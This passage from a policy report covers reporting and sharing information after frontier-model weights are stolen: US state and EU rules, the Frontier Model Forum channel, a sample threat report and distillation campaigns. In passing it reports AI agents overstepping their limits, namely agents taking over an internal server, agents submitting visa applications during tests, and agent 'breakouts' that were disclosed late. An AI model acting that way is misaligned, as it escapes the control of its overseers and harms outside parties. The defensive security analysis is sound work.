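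Much of the duplication is in paperwork, which one shared record of the facts can reduce. The first report under the Code contains most of what the state forms require. The developer only has to add why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. All three state laws also let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, once the state has designated one. New York would still require a copy at the same time, and Illinois requires the federal rule to include independent audits.

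### Whether the cloud provider or contractor has to report

The state laws require whoever trained the model to report. They do not require a report from a cloud provider that saw another developer's checkpoint being copied out, even if the provider trains frontier models itself, because it only has to report incidents involving its own models. The provider can still use the reporting channels, which the states must open to the public as well as to developers. But a theft that injures no one falls outside the laws' definition of an incident, whoever reports it.

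European law comes closer to requiring the provider to report. NIS2 clearly covers cloud companies, and under the 2024 regulation an incident is significant if a suspected malicious act compromises the confidentiality of data that the provider stores as part of its service. Read literally, this includes a customer's checkpoint. The provider could argue that its own systems worked correctly and the customer lost a password. An authority may well accept that argument, because providers would have to file a very large number of reports if every stolen customer password counted. The argument would be much less convincing if the thieves had broken into the provider's own administration tools.

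Any report would go to the authority in the country where the provider has its main EU establishment, which might be Ireland or Luxembourg even if the data centre is in Germany. It would not necessarily reach the developer. NIS2 requires a provider to tell customers, where appropriate, about significant incidents likely to disrupt its service, but copying a file does not disrupt the service. The GDPR is stricter, and requires a company that handles personal data for a customer to tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. No equivalent rule exists for weights, so the developer depends on the notice period in its contract.

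Whether a contractor must report an incident depends on its size and business. A sizeable firm that manages a developer's IT systems in Europe probably falls under NIS2 as a managed service provider, and an intrusion into one of its engineers' laptops may be a significant incident that the firm itself must report. A small company that tests models is probably not covered. The European Commission's Code calls for signatories to make it easier for outsiders to report serious incidents, for instance by telling them about a direct reporting channel. A developer could include that channel's contact details in every contractor's agreement.

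### How companies have used these rules

There is little public evidence about the AI laws so far, partly because reports to the states are exempt from public-records requests and California's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. That summary will not include any weight theft that causes no injury, unless a company reports it voluntarily or it qualifies for another reason.

Item 1.05 has a longer record, and one case resembles a theft of weights. On 12 January 2024, Microsoft detected a Russian state group in its corporate email. The group had guessed the password of an old test account and used it to reach the mailboxes of senior staff. Microsoft filed a notice under Item 1.05 a week later, saying the incident had not had a material impact on its operations. It amended the filing in March because the intruders had used information from the emails to get into some of its source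 code repositories.

The January notice did not cover what may have been the most valuable loss, but customers and other companies learned from it seven weeks earlier that the group was active. It was also one of several notices that companies filed under Item 1.05 in the item's first months for incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who headed the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to use a different item for such cases, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

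### The dispute over mandatory reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting mainly want governments to hear about danger in time to act. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argues that governments need to know about critical incidents, such as harm from unauthorised access to weights, so they can intervene before events become catastrophic. The injury condition in SB 53 works against that aim, because by the time stolen weights have caused an injury, the best chance of recovering the copy is long past.

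Even without the condition, a report at the deadline would rarely stop a theft in progress. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief would finish copying a terabyte of uncompressed weights within California's 15 days, and a heavily compressed copy within New York's 72 hours. A report is mainly useful afterwards, when an agency could warn other developers about the same intruders, link the case to its own intelligence or prepare for misuse of the model. California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator are not obvious choices for this work, although both may pass reports to other agencies. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that an authority can have a channel for receiving reports but lack the staff to act on them.

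Supporters also hope that if every developer had to describe thefts on the same form, the data would be comparable and an agency could see which routes intruders use most. The Frontier Model Forum answers that when definitions are vague, each company interprets them differently and the figures can't be compared. For example, the Code's five-day trigger is uncertain, so one signatory may report every unauthorised read of a checkpoint, another only confirmed copying, and a third only incidents in which the model itself took part.

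Critics also worry that lawyers will take over the process. The risk is real, but it depends on what triggers a report. Under SB 53, a lawyer only has to ask whether anybody was injured. Usually nobody was, so no report is required. A broad trigger with heavy fines encourages companies to over-report instead, as some did in early Item 1.05 filings when they disclosed incidents to be on the safe side. Either way, the authority gets a poor picture of what is happening.

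The report may also leak from the agency that receives it. In January 2024 intruders broke into a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments from US chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken the data, but it had to warn the companies that they might have. A detailed report on how someone reached a developer's weights would be just as attractive to other thieves. California and Illinois require officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report on, while New York only allows its office to consider them. Anonymised summaries won't help much either, because so few companies train frontier models that readers may guess which one a summary describes.

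Rules that require public filings also give attackers a way to put pressure on victims. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack, although Item 1.05 was not yet in force. American banking associations cited this kind of extortion in 2025 when they asked the SEC to withdraw the item.

The objection about premature reports is easier to answer. Most of these regimes accept a short first notice and allow or require later corrections, and the Code explicitly allows a developer to record what it doesn't yet know. Lawmakers could go further and require only the model, the time, the suspected route and a contact in the first three days. Investigators will normally have those facts already.

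Requiring developers to report every unauthorised read could produce too many reports for an agency to handle, but requiring them to report the theft of a full copy of a dangerous model should not, because such thefts should be rare. New York's abandoned wording came close to this narrower duty, because it required a report when there was evidence of increased risk, even if no one had been injured. However, developers would have had to judge the risk themselves, and they have an interest in finding it low. A legislature could reduce that discretion by requiring a report whenever someone copies, without authorisation, a model that the developer's own safety framework classes as dangerous.

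## Sharing reports between companies

A developer could file every report the law requires about a theft without other developers hearing of it, even if the same intruders were already inside their systems. But companies can warn one another directly, and the Frontier Model Forum runs a channel for this purpose.

### The Frontier Model Forum's channel

In March 2025, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from frontier AI, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of preparation with the members' experts and lawyers. During that year, the Forum tried the idea on a small scale. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get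 a model past its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, which are flaws that compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data
- threats, which are attempts to access or manipulate frontier models without permission, including details of the likely attackers, their methods and indicators
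- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

Copying a checkpoint would fall under threats. A flaw in the software that protects stored weights probably counts as a vulnerability, although the Forum's examples in that category are all attacks on how a model behaves.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including detecting unauthorised access, preparing for incidents and looking for the same weakness in the recipient's own systems. If a company learned from a report that a rival's new model was behind schedule, it would not be allowed to use this to plan its own launch. However, it would be hard to prove that a manager who had read the report ignored it when setting the launch date.

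The Frontier Model Forum has said little about what its members have exchanged. Its February 2026 *Progress Update* mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biological and cybersecurity prompts that have both harmless and harmful uses. In May it added that sharing had led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but it did not describe them.

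In June, the Forum's executive director testified to a US House subcommittee that all six members were party to the agreement, confirming this in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). He also described a private channel for sharing capabilities, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, and to value useful signals over a large volume of reports. He gave no example of one member warning another.

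None of these accounts states how many reports members have sent, how many members contributed or how quickly warnings arrived, and none mentions a case of access to weights. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an outside assessment from before the February update, called the details of implementation and use unclear, and they mostly still are. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed no newer progress update in September 2026. The Forum has good reasons to keep individual cases confidential, but it could publish yearly totals and typical delays without revealing much.

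### Companies outside the channel

Several developers of advanced models are not members of the Forum, including xAI, Mistral and the large Chinese companies. A US advisory on distillation in September 2026 named xAI's Grok among the targets, according to ITmedia's *「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態* (2026). At least one company with relevant evidence is therefore outside the Forum.

The three largest Western cloud providers belong to it, but smaller ones that run members' models, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, do not. Anthropic has also agreed a computing partnership with SpaceX, another non-member. Contractors and outside testers are not members either. In the invented case of the contractor's engineer, the contractor and the tester each held part of the evidence, but neither could have used the channel, so the developer would have had to contact them itself.

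The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Nvidia has formed a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which The National (2026) reports has at least 38 members, including SpaceX, Hugging Face, IBM, Cloudflare and Cisco. In August the alliance announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). If both channels operate, a developer may have to send the same warning twice to reach everyone who needs it.

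### What a useful report contains

Another company can act on a report only if it knows what to look for in its own logs. In the invented case, the developer could send the report below on Saturday, after cutting off the transfer. Its network addresses come from a range reserved for examples.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Handling | TLP:AMBER+STRICT (for staff of the receiving company who need it). Search logs only. Do not connect to the servers, because this may alert the intruder. |
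| Behaviour seen | A fake software update gave an intruder control of a contractor's laptop. The intruder used an engineer's account to read a checkpoint, then copied about 1 terabyte into a new storage area. A rented server downloaded data from there. |
| Time window | Monday 1 March, 08:00, to Saturday 6 March, 10:00 (UTC) |
| Indicators | Servers in 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255; SHA-256 hash of the fake update (attached) |
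| Confidence | 95% that an intruder controlled the account. About 400 gigabytes left, which may be a complete compressed copy. No view on who is responsible. |
| Suggested checks | Since 1 February: connections to these servers; the update's hash on staff and contractor laptops; accounts that read a checkpoint without a matching job and created a storage area within two days |
| Reply | By 18:00 today, whether or not anything matches |
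| Next update | Sunday 7 March, 12:00, or sooner if the facts change; telephone number of the duty officer |

The description of behaviour will stay useful longer than the addresses, because an intruder can rent a different server in minutes but may well repeat the sequence of reading, staging and downloading a checkpoint. Recipients can use the time window to decide how far back to search and whether they need to stop any records from expiring. The suggested checks start a month before the intrusion because the group may have attacked another company first.

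A single match with the address range would be weak evidence, because many honest customers rent servers from the same company. A match from an account that had just read a checkpoint would justify alerting someone immediately, even at night. The confidence entry stops a recipient from mistaking a possible full copy for a confirmed one.

The developer should ask each company to reply even if it finds no match. Without a reply, the developer cannot tell whether the company found nothing or never looked. If the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the intruder has also entered a particular company, and that company's search has an 80 percent chance of finding the intruder if they are there, a reply of "no match" reduces the 20 percent to about 5 percent (0.04 ÷ 0.84).

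The sample omits the model's name, the contractor's name and the detector that raised the alert, because recipients can run all the checks without them.

### STIX, TAXII and the Traffic Light Protocol

A security team would have to copy the addresses and hashes from a report like this one into its tools by hand. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for this information that software can read directly. Each indicator becomes a record with an identifier, a pattern to search for, the time from which it is valid and, optionally, an expiry time and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Other records can link the indicator to a piece of malware, an attacker or a technique. A recipient that finds a match can send back a "sighting", which identifies the indicator and gives the time and number of matches.

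TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for transmitting these records. A server holds collections of them, and each member's software regularly downloads everything added since it last checked. An address that one company adds can reach the other members' detectors within a few minutes.

Sharing reports quickly matters because attackers often reuse their methods and servers. Verizon analysed a set of attacks for its 2015 report on data breaches and found that three quarters had spread from the first victim to the second within a day. Most attacks of that kind hit many targets automatically, so a group that prepares carefully to steal weights from one developer may take longer to reach the next.

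STIX handles addresses and file hashes well but has no standard record for a model checkpoint or a training job. Companies can define extra fields for these, but they would have to agree on what the fields mean. Otherwise one company may record a "checkpoint read" every time a machine loads a model, while another records only reads by a person. Companies may still have to describe the suspicious sequence of events in writing. The Forum has not published which formats its members use.

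The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that specify how widely recipients may share a report. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use after a weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it | Name of a suspected insider |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Server addresses during the investigation |
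| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | Hash of a fake update that a cloud provider's customers should search for |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | The intruder's method, once the developer has closed the route |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public warning |

The difference between the two amber labels matters when a cloud provider receives the report. Under plain AMBER, the provider could warn any customer who needed to know, and one of them might be the thief. The labels cover only who may see the information. A recipient who obeys the label but blocks the addresses straight away may still show the intruder that somebody has noticed, so the sample gives separate instructions on what to do.

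The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a convention and does not create a legal duty by itself. To act against a recipient who ignores a TLP label, a company needs a contract, such as a membership agreement, that requires recipients to follow the labels.

### How companies shared evidence of distillation

The best-documented sharing between AI companies concerns distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It attributed over 13 million of the accounts' more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

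Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, so it could easily pass for an ordinary busy customer. The companies used proxy services, which resell access to AI models through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The networks also spread their requests across Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, so nobody could see all of the traffic from a single service.

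Anthropic identified the campaigns from features common to many accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

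In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, which supported Anthropic's conclusions. Anthropic also passed technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. It did not name the companies that helped or list the indicators. The indicators probably included network addresses and payment details, since Anthropic relied on these itself.

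The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that copying a model through distillation can reproduce its abilities without its safeguards. In April, Hindustan Times carried a Bloomberg story, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which cited unnamed sources as saying that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The sources said the exchange was limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed them to share.

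Anthropic's account is detailed, but outsiders cannot check the attributions, and Anthropic used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. The Hindustan Times article notes that the three US companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation. The case is therefore safer to use as evidence of how companies can combine clues than as a measure of the damage.

There is also little evidence that sharing reduced distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. These methods were mostly changes to Anthropic's own service. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company restricted how records of Claude's reasoning could move between accounts, added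 a two-stage classifier to block extraction, and limited or banned persistent abusers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the classifier's false-positive rate was below 0.1 percent and that tens of thousands of accounts were banned. Anthropic called for developers and cloud platforms to work together, but it did not publish an estimate of how much warnings from other companies had contributed to the reduction.

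### What carries over to stolen weights

Some of this cooperation would help after a theft of weights. The companies now have security contacts at their rivals and some experience of comparing evidence. As with distillation, shared payment details or a common proxy network can connect the accounts used in a weight theft, for instance if a group rents servers from one cloud provider and uses stolen credentials at another. A company that has already recorded the addresses of a proxy network used for distillation may be able to recognise them in another company's storage log.

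A theft of weights may leave much less evidence than distillation does. Distillation takes thousands or millions of requests and usually affects several developers at once, so each can find the pattern in its own traffic and compare it with the others' findings. A theft may involve one account, one checkpoint and a server that the thief never uses again. If the other companies search for that server and find nothing, they learn little about whether the same group has attacked them by another route.

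Companies also have more time to discuss a distillation campaign than a theft of weights. If a company receives an indicator of distillation a week late, it can still close accounts that would otherwise have collected data for months. A thief sending compressed weights at 1 megabyte per second could finish within a day. A channel that works well for distillation may therefore be too slow for weight theft unless somebody with permission to send a warning is on duty at night.

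Finally, a company loses less by disclosing that its model was distilled than by disclosing that its weights were stolen. The distillers used a public service, and developers across the industry have the same problem, whereas a theft of weights means that the developer's own security failed.

### Why a company might stay silent

A company that reports a theft takes on most of the risk and work but gets little of the benefit. It may lose customers or investors if the news gets out, and its lawyers have to check what it sends. The report can also help its rivals. A competitor could infer from the sample report that contractors' laptops were a weak point and that about 400 gigabytes could leave before the developer stopped the transfer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear penalties, legal claims or a competitive disadvantage.

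Let c be the cost of a report to the sender, r the benefit that comes back to the sender, v the benefit to each recipient and n the number of recipients. The group as a whole gains if

nv + r > c

but the sender gains only if r > c. Suppose a report costs its sender 10 units and brings back 3 units of useful replies, while each of the Forum's five other members gains 4. The group is 13 units better off, but the sender loses 7. A member that reads every report and sends none collects the benefit without paying anything. If all six reason this way, the channel stays empty and they all lose.

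These numbers are invented, but they help explain why distillation was a natural place to start. Reporting it has few drawbacks, and the sender gets a lot of useful information in return because the other companies have probably seen the same accounts. Reporting a weight theft has serious drawbacks, and the replies may all be "no match". Companies that expect to need help one day still have a reason to contribute if they believe the others will too.

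### What established sharing bodies do about it

Other industries have worked on this problem for decades through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), where companies in the same sector exchange warnings. American banks founded theirs in 1999. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and treats anonymity, near-miss reports and voluntary channels as choices whose merits depend on the setting. ISACs mainly address the problem by making reporting less burdensome for the sender or by making it harder for companies to receive warnings without sharing their own.

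The banks' ISAC lets members submit reports anonymously, so readers learn about an attack without learning who suffered it. This works much better with the ISAC's thousands of members than with the Forum's six. A Forum member that receives an anonymous report knows that one of five other companies sent it, and a detail about the cloud provider or the size of the model may reveal which. Admitting more companies would improve anonymity, but reports could also leak from each new member.

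The American electricity ISAC belongs to NERC, which also enforces security standards for the power grid. To address companies' fear of penalties, NERC keeps the ISAC's information away from its enforcement staff. The Forum has less need for such a barrier because it has no regulatory powers.

Automatic contribution does more to prevent free riding. In a programme that the electricity ISAC runs with the US Department of Energy, participating utilities install sensors at the edge of their networks to send traffic data to analysts. A utility therefore contributes without having to decide after each incident whether to admit it. AI developers could automatically share a narrow set of records, such as the outside addresses that contact their weight stores. Those stores should have few outside connections, so the records would reveal less about ordinary business than a full traffic feed would.

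When contribution is optional, many participants only receive information. In June 2018, Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to the US government's automated indicator exchange, while about 190 had signed up to receive indicators from it. Most did not send any, even though they could do so easily.

Evidence that sharing prevents attacks is harder to find. Companies that join an ISAC often have stronger security to begin with, so comparing members with non-members proves little. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, studied one large volunteer group in detail, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 members. Its list of malicious web domains mostly repeated what industry sources already contained. Existing detection services had already flagged 58.4 percent of the listed domains when the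 group added them, but only 25.1 percent of those related to COVID-19, the group's subject.

The group therefore added most within its speciality, although such domains made up less than 4 percent of the list. This supports the Forum's decision to keep its own scope narrow. Members can already buy lists of malicious servers from security companies, but not a description of how an intruder searched for checkpoints at another lab.

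One advantage of the Forum's small size is that its six member companies can easily see who is not contributing. The Forum could keep a private record, shared with all six, of whether and how quickly each member answered requests to search its logs. A member that did not answer would then have to explain why to companies whose help it may need later.

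## Exchanging information with governments voluntarily

A rival developer can search its own logs, but it can't track a foreign group across industries or require a hosting company to keep its records. Governments can do both, but they depend on developers to tell them about incidents.

### What each side can add

In the invented case of the contractor's engineer, a government cyber agency already knew that a certain group rented servers in the address range where the weights ended up. If the developer had called on Friday, the agency could have matched the address, described how the group usually behaves and checked whether other victims had reported the same servers. Some of that knowledge may be classified, so the agency might confirm a match without explaining it.

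The developer has no contract with the company that rents out the server, so it can only ask for help. Under US law, however, the authorities can send a hosting company a preservation request, which requires it to keep the relevant records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they renew the request. The authorities do not need a judge's approval for this and can use the time to apply for a court order.

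A central agency can also connect victims who don't know about each other. Suppose one group breaks into six companies, and each company independently notices and reports it with probability p. An agency with no other information needs at least two reports to find a link, and the chance of receiving them is

1 − (1 − p)⁶ − 6p(1 − p)⁵

The chance is 58 percent if p is 30 percent, and 11 percent if p is 10 percent. An agency that already has the group's addresses from its own intelligence needs only one report, which raises the chances to 88 and 47 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why an agency's own intelligence is most valuable when few companies report.

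Efforts against ransomware provide some evidence that voluntarily exchanging information with governments can work. In 2023 the US cybersecurity agency CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings to organisations whose systems ransomware groups had entered but whose files they had not yet locked. CISA relied heavily on tips from researchers and companies.

An agency that hears only of "a breach at an AI company" can't tell whether the breach involved an obsolete checkpoint or a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The developer therefore has to explain which model it was, what a thief could do with it, how much data left the developer's systems and what the files look like. It should also say who the agency may share this information with.

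### The American channels

The United States has several channels, most of which the government designed for something other than stolen weights.

| Channel | What it covers | State in December 2026 | Use after a weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Computer crime | Working | Preserving records and seizing servers |
| CISA's AI playbook | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | Published January 2025 | A template for the first report |
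| Automated Indicator Sharing | Addresses, file hashes and similar indicators | Running when auditors last reported, in September 2025 | Warning many organisations at once |
| AI-ISAC | AI-related threats to critical infrastructure | No known launch | None yet |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found with AI | Launched July 2026 | Reporting a flaw that the intruder used |
| Super Intelligence Force protocol | Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks at AI developers | In preparation | Possibly the theft itself |

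CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* six days before President Trump's second term began. It followed two exercises in 2024 in which agencies and AI companies rehearsed their response to an attack. The playbook explains how a company can send CISA information and what the agency may then do with it, such as comparing it with other reports and warning other organisations. Its checklist includes how the company discovered the problem, which systems it affects and what the company has done so far.

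A developer could fill in the checklist within an hour and add the file hashes, the server addresses and its estimate of how much data left its systems. The playbook sets no deadline and creates no duty on either side. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so a developer should check that its contact still works there.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI threats (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. Seven months later, CISA's Nick Andersen said the plan for the center was still a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He knew of no launch date and said that officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. There is no public sign that the center has opened, so a developer should not include it in an emergency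 plan.

Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, in June 2026, and the White House launched it in July. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security are in charge of it. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said that it should stop companies from wasting effort by working on the same software flaws. The White House declined to name the participants, but they include developers of open-source AI models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

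Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how Gold Eagle handles reports of flaws that AI models have found. Gold Eagle removes duplicates, checks that the flaws are real and passes them to software makers through VINCE, a disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. It could handle flaws like the one OpenAI reported to a software maker on 6 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents took over an internal server. If a weight thief used such a flaw, a report to Gold Eagle could help other labs fix it, but would not help trace the thief or the copied weights.

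### A protocol for telling the government about breaches

The channel most likely to cover stolen weights does not exist yet. On 4 October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

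At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force decided to develop a way for labs to give the government early warnings and regular notifications of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build the system. The task force also adopted its charter at the meeting, which started a 120-day period to develop its recommendations. If counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027.

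A theft of weights is a breach whether or not it hurts anyone, so the protocol could cover the cases that the laws of California, New York and Illinois leave out. Its usefulness will depend on details the White House has yet to publish, such as the deadline and form for reports and which agencies may see them. Including jailbreaks could also cause trouble, because people find new ones all the time and an office that receives them all may overlook the report of a stolen checkpoint.

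It is also unclear how voluntary the protocol will be. The task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Clayton has said mandatory reporting is under consideration. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) links this to a case in which Anthropic's agents, during tests, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor said the government would not simply wait for companies to report on themselves and was considering ways to check their safety claims.

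Companies may hesitate to share information with a body that also coordinates enforcement. The FTC's chairman is one of the task force's leaders, and the task force plans a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection with the FTC and the Justice Department. A developer that sends an early warning could therefore be giving evidence to agencies that may later take it to court. The protocol would benefit from a barrier like the one between the American electricity ISAC and its regulator's enforcement staff.

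The task force has discussed the fear of legal consequences among a different group, operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies. At its meeting on 12 November, it considered how to encourage them to report attacks and weaknesses, according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. CNA notes that AI firms had often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

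On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to discuss the voluntary accord that these companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed:

- by 31 December 2026, an internal team and an external auditor to monitor model safety, and an announced process for introducing internal controls
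- by 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls, and a first meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

CNA's reported results do not include the notification protocol. The controls concern models that enter other systems unexpectedly, which was the problem in the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could follow them closely without examining who has read the weight files. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, were not on the White House's list of participants, so a protocol limited to the companies in that meeting would miss much of the evidence in cloud logs.

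### An advisory that went the other way

The clearest recent example of a government sharing information with developers is a joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies published it on 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

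Anthropic had named three of these companies in February, based mainly on traffic to its own models. The agencies named six and described activity against four developers. They also explained how the companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them.

The advisory gives developers signs to look for in their logs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several, including accounts that run without a break, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and groups of accounts that act together. The agencies suggest giving suspected operators subtly altered answers or moving them to a weaker model without telling them.

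Developers should check the advisory's claims against their own records, because some of its dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used several American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. These include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both its models, which may explain part of the mismatch. Still, a developer that searched only the stated months could miss relevant traffic.

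The advisory appeared seven months after Anthropic's post. A warning about a theft of weights would come too late to stop it if it took that long. The advisory is also public, so the accused companies can read its list of signs and change their behaviour.

The advisory's third main recommendation is for model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare what they see. This would also help against weight theft, but the summary that makes the recommendation does not name an organisation to run the exchange.

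### How Automated Indicator Sharing declined

CISA has run such an exchange for cyberattacks in general since 2016. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free service that passes indicators between the computers of federal agencies, companies and other participants. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has audited it repeatedly, and the figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

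| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

DHS OIG (2020) reported that CISA's information-sharing programme had more participants and more indicators, but asked CISA to improve the quality of the information and hire more staff. DHS OIG (2022) again found limited progress on quality. An indicator such as an IP address gives the recipient little to act on, however quickly it arrives, if nothing explains how an attacker used it.

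Participation in AIS halved between 2020 and 2021, and the number of indicators shared fell sharply the year after. The Washington Times (2024) attributes the 93 percent fall in indicators between 2020 and 2022 to one federal agency, which stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into AIS. Other participants were also leaving, and by 2022 the number of participants was the lowest since 2017, according to The Record.

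The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant. A cybersecurity platform that joined in March supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. It added more than 4 million to each, so everyone else together contributed fewer than 2.3 million of the year's total. The inspector general warned that the programme could shrink again if its main contributors left, and found that CISA had not done enough to recruit others.

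AIS cost an average of $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. It is hard to tell whether the service was worth the cost, because the auditors asked 135 participants for their views and only ten replied, all private organisations. Those the auditors interviewed found the service useful, but participants who no longer cared about it had less reason to reply. CISA told the auditors that it had no immediate plans to end the service and would finish a review of its costs and benefits by June 2026.

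Losing one participant would do even more harm to a channel for reporting weight theft, because so few companies develop frontier models. If one of six equal contributors left, the channel would lose a sixth of its reports, and the others might wonder whether to leave too. The federal agency's departure suggests that developers should be able to inspect the security of the system that will hold their reports before they send any. The operator could measure success by how often a warning led a recipient to find an intruder, and how long that took. The number of indicators shared would be a poor measure, since one warning about a group that is copying checkpoints could be worth more than a long list of malicious addresses.

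### Britain, the European Union and across borders

In the United Kingdom, a developer can voluntarily report an attack to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC also runs a free service called Early Warning, with which British organisations can register their internet addresses and domain names. The NCSC alerts them if these appear in reports of malicious activity, including some reports that are not available commercially. This gives a contractor or small testing firm access to government information even if it has no security team.

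The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for developers under voluntary agreements. It could help the NCSC judge what a stolen model might do, particularly if it had already tested that model. A developer should still call the NCSC and the police first, because the institute is not an emergency service.

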